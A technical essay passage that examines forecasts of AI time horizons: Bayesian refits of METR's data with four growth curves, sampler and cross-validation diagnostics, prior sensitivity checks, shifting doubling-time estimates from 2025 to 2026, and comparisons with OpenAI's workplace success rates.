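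The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap is also growing. He says the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A growing gap is a more serious challenge to forecasts than a constant one, but Naam's evidence covers four months at one company and uses the 80% success rate, where the estimated horizon depends most on the shape of the curve.

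OpenAI's figures also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve the company's models. On METR's curve for Opus 4.6, a drop that large corresponds to a more than fiftyfold increase in task length, though the two kinds of work may also differ in length.

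## A Bayesian refit of METR's data: four growth curves that fit equally well

METR's logistic curves give one horizon for each AI system. To turn the horizons into a forecast, METR adds a second step, which *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) writes as a straight line:

$$\log h_j=\beta_0+\beta_1 d_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the horizon of system $j$ and $d_j$ is its release date. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, so extending the line assumes that growth will stay exponential. Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, replaced both steps with a single Bayesian model and tried other curves. Four of them fitted the past data about equally well but gave very different dates for long horizons.

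### One model for tasks, systems and dates

Moss started from the two-parameter logistic model, a form of item response theory that examiners have used since the 1960s. Besides a difficulty, each question has a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. "What is 3×2?" has low discrimination because almost everyone gets it right. If AI systems are the students and METR's tasks are the questions, the chance $p_{ij}$ that system $j$ succeeds at task $i$ satisfies

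$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=a_i(\theta_j-b_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the system's ability, $b_i$ the task's difficulty and $a_i$ its discrimination.

Ability in an exam has no natural unit, but METR's tasks come with human times. The model therefore ties difficulty to the time $t_i$ that a task takes people:

$$b_i=c+k\ln t_i+\varepsilon_i$$

A system's 50% horizon is the human time at which the average difficulty equals its ability. The error $\varepsilon_i$, which has standard deviation $\sigma$, allows for the large differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, and at two standard deviations the factor is about 22.

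In the last part of the model, ability follows a curve over release dates, plus a random term for each system, because two systems released on the same day may differ in ability. Moss tried four curves and kept the rest of the model the same: a straight line, which makes the horizon grow exponentially; a quadratic, which makes growth speed up; a power law, which can make it speed up or slow down; and an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. Since the software estimates all the parts together, uncertainty about the tasks carries through to the forecast dates.

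Moss assumed that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and saw little curvature when checking this. *BRIDGE* (2026), which fits a similar model to several benchmarks, also finds a linear relationship, with horizons doubling about every six months. Nguyen and Fithian later found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, but the shape of the relationship beyond METR's longest tasks matters more for very long horizons.

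### The same past, different futures

The main analysis used METR's enlarged task suite and covered models up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The linear curve gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1). The other curves have no single doubling time. The table gives the mean dates at which the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years, with 95% credible intervals. Moss took the 125-year figure, a possible requirement for an automated coder, from the AI Futures Project.

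| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic curves give mean dates that are 10 months apart for the one-month horizon and 31 months apart for the 125-year horizon. For the 125-year horizon, the quadratic curve's mean date is a year and a half before the start of the linear curve's interval. The linear interval covers only uncertainty about the slope, so a forecaster who published it alone would leave out a larger uncertainty about the curve's shape.

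Curves can match closely over the past data and still give different forecasts. Suppose horizons now double 2.8 times a year and 15 doublings remain. These take 5.4 years at a constant pace, but 4.0 years if the pace rises by half a doubling per year, every year. Over two and a half years of past data, that acceleration shifts the horizon by at most about 30% from a constant-pace trend, while METR's estimate for a single system is often uncertain by a factor of two.

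The power law could have fitted slowing growth, but its posterior favoured accelerating growth. That result may depend on where the data start. METR's Thomas Kwa pointed out in the comments that there were results back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted the curves to all the available data, and their scores were even closer together. Including the systems before Claude 3.5 Sonnet also put a kink in the trend that no single smooth curve fitted well.

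Moss also tried a fifth curve, on which the horizon becomes infinite at some finite date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so an interval for it would almost entirely reflect the modeller's assumptions, even though it would look like the others in the table.

### Whether the simulation has settled

Moss fitted the models in Stan, a program that draws samples from a posterior distribution, and ran four chains of 1,000 draws each after a warm-up. Anyone using such a fit should check the chains before using it to estimate dates.

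The usual first check is R-hat. For chains of $N$ draws each,

$$\hat R=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W+\frac{1}{N}B}{W}}$$

where $W$ is the average variance within a chain and $B/N$ is the variance of the chain means. If the chain means have a variance equal to 5% of $W$, R-hat is about $\sqrt{1.05}$, or 1.025. That is too high for Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, who recommend using the draws only if R-hat is below 1.01. Their limit allows the chain means a variance of about 2% of $W$. The older limit of 1.1 allowed 21%. They also split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, so that a single chain that is still drifting raises R-hat.

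The formula compares means, so it can miss chains that differ only in spread. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains, one with a third of the variance of the others, and the traditional R-hat did not detect the difference. Their improved version replaces the draws with their ranks and also checks how far the draws lie from the median. In a forecast, a chain stuck near the middle of the posterior makes a 95% interval too narrow while leaving the median date about right.

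Low R-hat isn't enough by itself, because successive draws in a chain resemble each other and so carry less information than independent ones. The effective sample size of $M$ chains is

$$S_{\text{eff}}=\frac{NM}{1+2\sum_t\rho_t}$$

where $\rho_t$ is the correlation between draws $t$ steps apart. With 4,000 draws and $\rho_t=0.9^t$, the denominator is 19 and the draws are worth about 210 independent ones. Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least 400. They also recommend a separate figure for the tails, since a sampler often explores these less well than the centre.

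Stan also warns of divergent transitions. Its sampler simulates a particle gliding over a surface shaped by the posterior. The simulation runs in small steps, and where the surface curves too sharply for the step size, the simulated path diverges from the true one. Models with a separate error for every task are prone to this. When $\sigma$ is near zero, all the task errors must be too, so the posterior narrows like a funnel. Divergent transitions there suggest that the sampler is missing the narrow part, even when R-hat looks fine. Modellers can use smaller steps, or write each error as $\sigma$ times a standard normal variable, which removes much of the funnel.

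Moss's post does not report R-hat or effective sample sizes, but the code is public, so others can compute them.

A sampler can also converge perfectly on a bad model. Modellers look for this problem with predictive checks, which simulate data from the model. In a prior predictive check, they simulate from the priors before using any results. Suppose ability is on the scale of the natural logarithm of task length, and the prior for its yearly growth is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Simulations would show that this prior, which looks suitably vague, gives a 16% chance of horizons growing more than 148-fold a year and a 50% chance of their shrinking.

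A posterior predictive check simulates new results from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones on a feature the model might have got wrong. For METR's data, a good feature to check is how often an AI gets the same result on every attempt at a task. The task errors in Moss's model explain some of this consistency, but they make a task equally harder or easier for every AI. Nguyen and Fithian added a term for the remaining correlation between one AI's attempts at the same task. A model without such a term would probably simulate too many mixed results and give intervals that are too narrow.

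### What a leave-one-out score tests

To compare the curves, Moss used leave-one-out cross-validation. The idea is to remove one result, fit the model to all the others, and take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the result that actually occurred. Adding these up gives a score:

$$\text{elpd}_{\text{loo}}=\sum_i \ln p(y_i\mid y_{-i})$$

where $y_{-i}$ means all the data except result $i$. Refitting the model for every result would take far too long. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, showed how to approximate the score by reweighting the draws from a single fit. Their method comes with a diagnostic, $k$, for each result. If it exceeds 0.7, that result has too much influence on the fit for the approximation to be safe.

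The four curves' scores differed by at most about 6 points. If there were 3,000 results, for example, that gap would mean the best curve gave the actual outcome about 0.2% more probability than the worst, on average. The average squared error of the predicted probabilities was also nearly the same for all four, at 0.067.

It seems right to call the 6-point difference a tie. Analysts usually compare such a difference with its standard error, but Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) found in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* that this standard error is often too small, and that the comparison is poorly calibrated when two models make similar predictions.

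However, the curves would probably have tied even if one of them were much better at forecasting. When the software removes one of GPT-5.2's results, it keeps that system's results on all the other tasks. Those already determine its ability quite well, so the curve over release dates adds almost nothing to the prediction. The score mostly measures how well the model fills gaps in a table of tasks and AI systems, and that part of the model is the same for all four curves. METR and Nguyen and Fithian left out whole families of tasks, which is a better test of predictions for unfamiliar tasks but is still a weak test of predictions for future AI systems.

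Leave-future-out validation comes closer to what a forecaster does. The modeller fits the curve to the first $i$ observations, scores its predictions for the next $M$, then moves forward in time and repeats:

$$\sum_i \ln p(y_{i+1},\dots,y_{i+M}\mid y_1,\dots,y_i)$$

Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, compared the two methods on 98 years of water levels in Lake Huron. Their model scored −88.9 with leave-one-out, but −93.5 when it predicted each year from earlier years only. Leave-one-out makes the task too easy, because the model can use the levels of 1951 and 1953 to estimate the level of 1952. They found a similar gap for cherry blossom dates in Kyoto. In simulations, the bias was worst for series with a trend, and METR's data have one. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022)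 describes a more general approach, in which the modeller removes a group of related observations along with the one to be predicted.

One could fit each curve to METR's data on systems released by the end of 2024 and score its predictions for every result from 2025. This would be a fairer test, but not a very powerful one. A new system's results all depend on one ability, so each release counts as roughly one observation of the trend, however many tasks it attempts. The test would also cover forecasts only months ahead, so it could not check an extrapolation to 125 years.

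Waiting will make the curves easier to distinguish. On Moss's mean dates, the quadratic curve reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027, when the linear curve is still at about a fifth of that. A fivefold gap is well outside METR's usual error, if METR has tasks long enough to measure it.

### Two meanings of an 80% horizon

Differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length also make the horizon ambiguous at success rates other than 50%. An 80% horizon could be the length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length (Moss called this "typical") or on a task picked at random from those of that length ("marginal").

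The two definitions differ because hard tasks lower the average more than easy tasks raise it. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty. With Moss's estimate of the spread and a discrimination of 1, its chance is 95% on a task one standard deviation easier and 47% on a task one standard deviation harder, which average to 71%. The tasks have to be shorter to bring the average back to 80%. At a 50% success rate the effects cancel (82% and 18%), so the two definitions agree.

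The marginal definition is more useful for predicting how an AI will do on work that nobody has sorted by difficulty, and Nguyen and Fithian also use it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes under the typical definition and 0.8 minutes under the marginal one. METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR was reporting something like the typical horizon and overstating AI's ability at 80% success by about a factor of ten.

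METR's statisticians disagreed. Kwa replied that METR's figure is closer to marginal. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of about the same length, including hard ones, and never calculates an average difficulty. Barry agreed, explaining that variation between tasks makes the fitted curve shallower, so the curve already allows for it. Moss accepted that "typical" was the wrong description but doubted that the figure was marginal, since METR doesn't explicitly average over the variation.

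They also got very different numbers. For the newest system then in the analysis, Kwa put METR's 80% horizon at 42 minutes, Moss's typical horizon at about 110 and Moss's marginal horizon at about 5. Barry had built a separate Bayesian model that also used the marginal definition, but its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's.

Barry attributed the gap to Moss's use of a single $\sigma$ for all tasks, including those for which METR had only an expert's estimate of the human time. Errors in these estimates then look like differences in difficulty, which inflates $\sigma$ and shortens the marginal horizon. Barry handled the two kinds of task separately and defined the horizon only for tasks that people had completed. Moss found this explanation plausible, and had already warned in the post that treating human times as exact made every interval too narrow. The claim that METR's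 80% horizons are ten times too long therefore looks too strong, although the true marginal figure remains very uncertain. Moss thought that answers about 80% horizons still depended mostly on priors.

The dispute affects dates less than horizons. With the linear curve, moving from typical to marginal delays an 80% horizon of 125 years from December 2032 to August 2034. With the quadratic curve, the date moves from February to December 2030. Both delays are shorter than the gap between the curves, because changing the definition lowers the whole trend but doesn't change how fast it rises.

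### Noisy human times and a bend in 2024

Moss had wanted to treat each human time as an unknown quantity, but had only the average for each task. Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, found the individual timings in METR's public files and used them to build the missing part of the model.

Moss had suggested that the timings follow a Weibull distribution, which is often used for the time until something fails. But the logarithm of a Weibull variable always has its longer tail on the fast side, whereas the logarithms of the real timings had heavy tails, with the longer one on the slow side. The Weibull also had the worst leave-one-out score, at −1219.3, compared with −1164.9 for a log-normal and −1097.5 for a Student-t distribution, which has heavy tails. Leave-one-out is a sensible test here because the question is about the scatter of the timings, not about the future, and the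 gaps of 54 and 67 points are much larger than the 6 points that separated the growth curves.

Korenblit also tried assuming a larger error in the experts' estimates. The first version assumed a standard deviation of 0.8 in the logarithm, a factor of about 2.2. Barry had heard that only about 60% of estimates fell within a factor of 3 of the measured times, from which Korenblit derived a standard deviation of about 1.25, or a factor of 3.5. The results changed little, and the value in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is 1.05, between the two, so this assumption is probably not a major worry for the fit as a whole.

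The second extension tested a line with a bend. Moss had considered putting one around the release of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 but skipped it, partly because the fits took so long. Korenblit's fit put the bend in early 2024, where the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. The bent line received 64% of the stacking weight against the straight one. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win", because the two fitted almost equally well.

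Stacking is a way of combining forecasts from several models. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, choose the weights $w_k$, which add up to 1, to maximise the leave-one-out score of the mixture:

$$\max_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln \sum_k w_k\, p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)$$

Stacking differs from Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its posterior probability. Suppose two fixed forecasts, A and B, cover 100 results. On half of them, A gave the actual outcome a probability of 80% and B gave 40%. On the other half, A gave 40% and B gave 70%. Starting from equal odds, Bayesian averaging puts 99.9% of the weight on A. Stacking puts two thirds on A and one third on B, because that mixture predicts better than either forecast alone.

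Bayesian averaging works well if one of the models is true, but nobody believes that any of these growth curves is. The method is also very sensitive to how vague the priors are. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1. Widening its prior's standard deviation from 10 to 100 barely changes the parameter's estimate but cuts the model's posterior probability about tenfold.

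A stacking weight of 64% is therefore not a 64% probability that growth changed pace in 2024. The weight is also calculated from leave-one-out scores, which barely test the growth curve. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari suggest stacking with leave-future-out scores for time series, which would suit this comparison better.

With the bent line, a forecaster can accept the recent speed-up without expecting another. On a quadratic curve, the speed-up is part of a steady acceleration that continues, while on the bent line growth stays at its new pace. The dates at which the two curves reach a time horizon of 125 years probably differ by years, and choosing between them depends on reasons from outside the data, such as whether very long tasks stop getting harder for AI.

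### How to test the priors

Moss did not test how sensitive the results were to the priors, and expected the priors not to matter much because there was a lot of data. AI coding tools had chosen the priors, and Moss thought they looked reasonable. The data about tasks is plentiful, with several attempts by each system at each of 228 tasks. But the growth curve is fitted to the abilities of only about twenty AI systems, so the priors on its shape deserve much more suspicion than the priors on task difficulty.

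The direct test is to refit the model with other reasonable priors. For the quadratic curve, one might halve and double the standard deviation of the prior on its curvature, then see how far the 125-year date moves. This is reliable but slow, especially with several priors to test.

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, offer a faster method that needs no refitting. They raise the prior to a power $\alpha$:

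$$p_\alpha(\theta\mid y)\propto p(\theta)^{\alpha}\,p(y\mid\theta)$$

Raising the prior to a power $\alpha$ above 1 strengthens it, and a power below 1 weakens it. For a normal prior, this divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{\alpha}$. The software gets the new posterior by giving each existing draw a weight of $p(\theta)^{\alpha-1}$. It then raises the likelihood to a power in the same way, which is roughly like having more or less data.

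In the doubling-time example from the start, a prior centred on 7 months and data pointing to 4 gave a posterior mean of 4.6. Setting $\alpha=2$ on the prior raises the mean to 5.0, while setting it on the likelihood lowers the mean to 4.3. The first shift is about 0.9 posterior standard deviations. Kallioinen and colleagues measure sensitivity by the distance between the old and new posteriors. Their suggested warning level corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations when $\alpha$ doubles, so this prior would trigger the warning.

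If the posterior is sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood, as it is here, the two probably conflict. If it is sensitive to the prior but hardly to the likelihood, the data are weak, as one would expect for the date of Moss's singularity. Most modellers hope for a posterior that is sensitive only to the likelihood.

Kallioinen and colleagues show that a prior can distort an estimate without anyone noticing. They predicted people's body fat from 13 measurements and gave every coefficient the same, seemingly harmless prior. The estimates all looked reasonable, but the test flagged the one for wrist size. Wrists vary much less than waists, so a suitable coefficient for wrist size could be further from zero than the prior made likely. After they rescaled the priors, the estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86.

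For layered models like Moss's, Kallioinen and colleagues advise scaling only the top-level priors, such as those on $\sigma$ and the growth curve, and not the distribution that links each task's error to $\sigma$. Strengthening the likelihood has a similar effect to adding observations within each group, rather than adding groups. For METR's data, that means more attempts by the same AI systems, which would do little to settle the shape of growth. Power-scaling also can't move a prior's centre without changing its width, or replace one growth curve with another, so a forecaster still has to refit the model to test those changes.

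A forecaster should vary the growth curve first, then the priors on the quadratic's curvature and the power law's exponent, and the earliest AI system included. After these, the forecaster should vary the spread of systems around the curve, the spread of task difficulty and the errors in human task times. Each time, the forecaster should record the date when the horizon reaches the required length, because a small change in curvature can move that date by years.

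Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear. If a forecaster expects growth to speed up for reasons that METR's data can't show, a prior that expresses that expectation is legitimate and should stay in the model. Readers should be able to see how many years it adds to or removes from the forecast.

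## The doubling time from 2025 to 2026: an estimate that kept moving

Many timeline forecasts depend on METR's doubling time, and METR's headline estimate almost halved in twenty months. The first estimate, in March 2025, was about 7 months. In January 2026, METR reported 131 days (4.3 months) for AI systems released since 2023, and in November 2026 it reported about 3.6 months. If a milestone is ten doublings away, the first figure implies a wait of 70 months and the last implies 36 months.

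AI progress probably sped up over this period. But METR also changed its tasks and the date from which it measured the trend, and those changes account for much of the fall in the estimated doubling time.

### How a trend line gives a doubling time

With horizons $h_j$ in base-2 logarithms and release dates $d_j$ in years, the slope $b$ of METR's straight trend line is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is $12/b$ months. The least-squares slope is

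$$b=\frac{\sum_j (d_j-\bar d)\log_2 h_j}{\sum_j (d_j-\bar d)^2}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average release date. A system's influence is proportional to how far its date lies from that average. The oldest and newest systems matter most, while a revised estimate for one in the middle hardly changes the slope.

Starting the trend line at a later date excludes the slower growth of earlier years but makes the estimate less precise. If $n$ systems come out at regular intervals over $T$ years and scatter around the line with standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the slope is roughly $s\sqrt{12}/(T\sqrt n)$. If $s$ is 0.6 doublings and the slope is 2.8 doublings a year, twelve systems over three years give a 95% range of about 3.8 to 5 months for the doubling time. Six systems over eighteen months give a range of about 3 to 7 months.

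METR's published intervals come from its bootstrap over tasks and attempts, so they leave out both this scatter and the choice of start date.

### New tasks and later start dates

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for its old and enlarged task suites, with 95% intervals for some of them.

| Systems in the fit | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
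| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The start date affects the doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. On the old tasks, moving the start date from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by 44%, while changing the tasks cuts it by at most 21%. The systems released during 2025 made little difference to the long-run doubling time, which METR still rounded to 7 months.

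The new tasks steepened the trend since 2023 because they lowered the estimates for old systems and raised those for recent ones. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. GPT-4 strongly affects the slope of a fit that begins in 2023 because it is at the start of the line. It affects the slope less in the fit since 2019, where it is much nearer the middle, and METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The slope of that fit stayed the same, but the data follow a straight line slightly less closely.

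Comparing the same two systems on both suites helps isolate the effect of the tasks. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 about 32 months later. On the old suite, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes to 289 minutes, doubling every 172 days. On the new one, it rose from 3.5 minutes to 320 minutes, doubling every 151 days. The regression estimates differ by more than this, partly because METR retested only 14 of its 33 systems, so the two fits don't use quite the same systems.

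METR notes that the new estimate of 131 days falls inside the old interval, but it is only barely inside, and the old estimate of 165 days falls outside the new interval. A shift this large is somewhat surprising for two suites that share most of their tasks, though it fits METR's view that the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty.

Two technical changes affected the estimate less. METR moved to new testing software, which lowered GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. In March, METR (2026) also corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons more than early ones. Reducing the newest system's horizon by 20% removes a third of a doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time since 2023 by about 5%.

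### The November figure

The new suite in the November 2026 report by Kinniment and colleagues contains much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that most of the suite's human times were estimated rather than measured.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. That is shorter than January's estimate of 131 days for systems since 2023, though within its interval of 107 to 161 days, and longer than January's estimate of 89 days for systems since 2024. The new headline estimate is therefore weak evidence that growth sped up again during 2026.

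Two news reports, Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), misstated the original chart's doubling time as about four months. The original figure was seven months, and four months roughly matches the trend since 2023 on the January suite. A reader of either article would conclude that the pace had barely changed since 2025.

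### Testing whether the slope has settled

A forecaster can test whether growth is steady by refitting the trend line after each release, keeping the tasks and the start date fixed. If growth is exponential, the slope should move both up and down, and by less as more systems are added. A run of revisions in one direction suggests that growth is not exponential.

A change in the doubling time takes a while to detect. Suppose it drops from 7 months to 4. The horizon would be only about 1.6 times the old trend's value after six months, which is within METR's usual error for a single system, and 2.4 times after a year. A trend fitted over many years also responds slowly, because the older systems still affect its slope. METR's estimate from data since 2019 hardly moved while its more recent trend steepened.

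A more direct test adds a bend at some date $\tau$:

$$\log_2 h_j=a+b\,d_j+c\max(0,\,d_j-\tau)+e_j$$

Here $a$ sets the height of the line and $e_j$ is system $j$'s distance from it. The slope is $b$ before the bend and $b+c$ after it, so we test whether $c$ differs from zero. If the analyst tries every date for $\tau$ and keeps the best one, the usual significance test will detect a bend too often, because some date will always improve the fit by chance. One remedy is to simulate many datasets from a straight line, search each for its best bend, and count how often the fit improves by at least as much as it did in the real data.

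Korenblit's extension of Moss's model put a bend in the trend in early 2024, but it did not fit clearly better than a straight line. Epoch AI has stronger evidence. It found a clear acceleration in several of the four measures of capability it examined, apparently coinciding with the first reasoning models in 2024, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI warns that its benchmarks lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

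The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes probably doesn't explain the bend, even though leading systems crossed that range in 2024 and early 2025. METR's published horizons closely match the abilities in Nguyen and Fithian's model, so the acceleration appears in ability as well as in hours. They do not dispute the exponential trend, and their model does not use release dates.

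### Errors in the human times

In late November 2026, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times, which METR treats as exact, through to the horizons and the doubling time. The analysis allowed for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people had completed, and tasks with no successful human attempt.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people's times would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Ordinary uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%.

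The doubling time is robust to errors in recorded task length because only a relative error that grows with length can change the slope. Suppose true length is proportional to recorded length raised to the power $1+\gamma$. Gaps between horizons on the logarithmic scale are then multiplied by $1+\gamma$, and the doubling time is divided by the same number. A 10% change requires $\gamma$ of about 0.1. The ratio of true to recorded length would then be $1800^{0.1}$, or about 2.1, times as large for a 30-hour task as for a one-minute task.

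ErnestScribbler identified a bias that could make the estimated doubling time too long, but lacked the data to test it. If the people who attempted METR's harder tasks were also stronger engineers, the recorded times understate how long those tasks would take an ordinary engineer. Correcting the times would lengthen the horizons of recent systems most, and so shorten the estimated doubling time.

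This is good evidence that noisy human times aren't responsible for the trend. But choosing 2024 instead of 2019 as the start date still more than halves the doubling time on the January suite.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A measure built from other tests can show whether the acceleration extends beyond METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, introduced by Ho and colleagues in 2025, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses item response theory, which can compare two systems even if they were tested on mostly different benchmarks, as long as results from other systems link those benchmarks.

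Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index, unlike METR's approach, isn't tied to an outside unit such as human time. It can therefore draw on many more benchmarks, but a gain of ten points has no obvious meaning.

Epoch AI estimates that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4.

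These are very close to METR's figures of 4.3 and 3.6 months. The first match means little, because the five-point rule describes how the two measures moved together among systems METR had tested, so using it to convert one trend was bound to give roughly the other. The second match is a little more informative, because OpenAI's figure covers a later period.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the largest acceleration on record. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that the company's use of AI in its own research probably accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

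This estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Naam also notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the faster growth to higher spending and other inputs. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

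One company's pace can nearly double while the frontier's pace changes much less. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's longer-run trend.

### A forecast that looked too low within weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any AI system would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The leading system at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5 hours. If the trend since 2019 of slightly under two doublings a year continued, the longest horizon would reach a little less than 20 hours. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

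Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 alone could not have refuted Cotra's forecast, because on the path to her January median, a system released in February would have had a horizon of about 7 hours, which is inside METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra knew this and said she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. She put more weight on the individual results. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also completed some precisely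 specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public systems at up to 27 hours on the new suite, while Faisal's article gives about a working week. Neither figure is above the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast, and both are far below 100 hours. The tasks differ from the ones she had in mind, so the comparison is imperfect. Even so, the January forecast has held up better than the revision that replaced it. Opus 4.6 had come out only ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and fast progress between two releases is a poor guide to the following ten months.

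Cotra also doubted that the time horizon would remain a meaningful measure. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they can usually split a project that takes months. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks and coordinate, they might make steady progress on projects of almost any length, and horizons could then rise sharply with little further gain in ability. She expected this to work only partly, because dividing up a large project is itself a long and difficult task.

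### Slower growth in the workplace

Naam's critique compares these trends with records of how AI companies use their own systems. He calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart and the capabilities index are 41 and 33 times as long.

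If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would delay a forecast by five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's November rate. But Naam thinks the gap is growing, and Faisal reports that it has roughly tripled since June. Slow workplace progress alone would not produce that increase. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon grows about 2.2-fold in the four months to October, so the gap would have grown only that much even if the workplace horizon had not grown at all. Part of the widening must come from comparing the workplace with projections that rise faster than METR's measured trend.

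The success rates that OpenAI published allow a rough check. The October rates of 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight were up from 23% and 13% in March. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's rates gives these horizons:

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 51 minutes | about 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
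| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

Workplace growth was somewhat slower than growth on METR's tests at 50% success, and it almost stopped at 80%. Agents improved a great deal on long tasks, which flattened the curve relating success to task length and held down its estimate for short tasks. The 80% figures are also extrapolations, because both ranges of tasks are much longer than 16 minutes. Naam's conclusion is therefore fair for work that needs high reliability, but a forecaster who uses 50% horizons should slow the trend far less.

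OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and the company warns that their choices may have changed as the agents improved. The success rates understate progress if staff now assign harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if staff have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. METR's fixed suite avoids this problem, though its tasks are less like real work.

### Work that is hard to score

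Most of the evidence for a short doubling time comes from tasks with checkable answers, which also suit reinforcement learning, the training method behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics. For its November report, METR added tasks that require judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the systems rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

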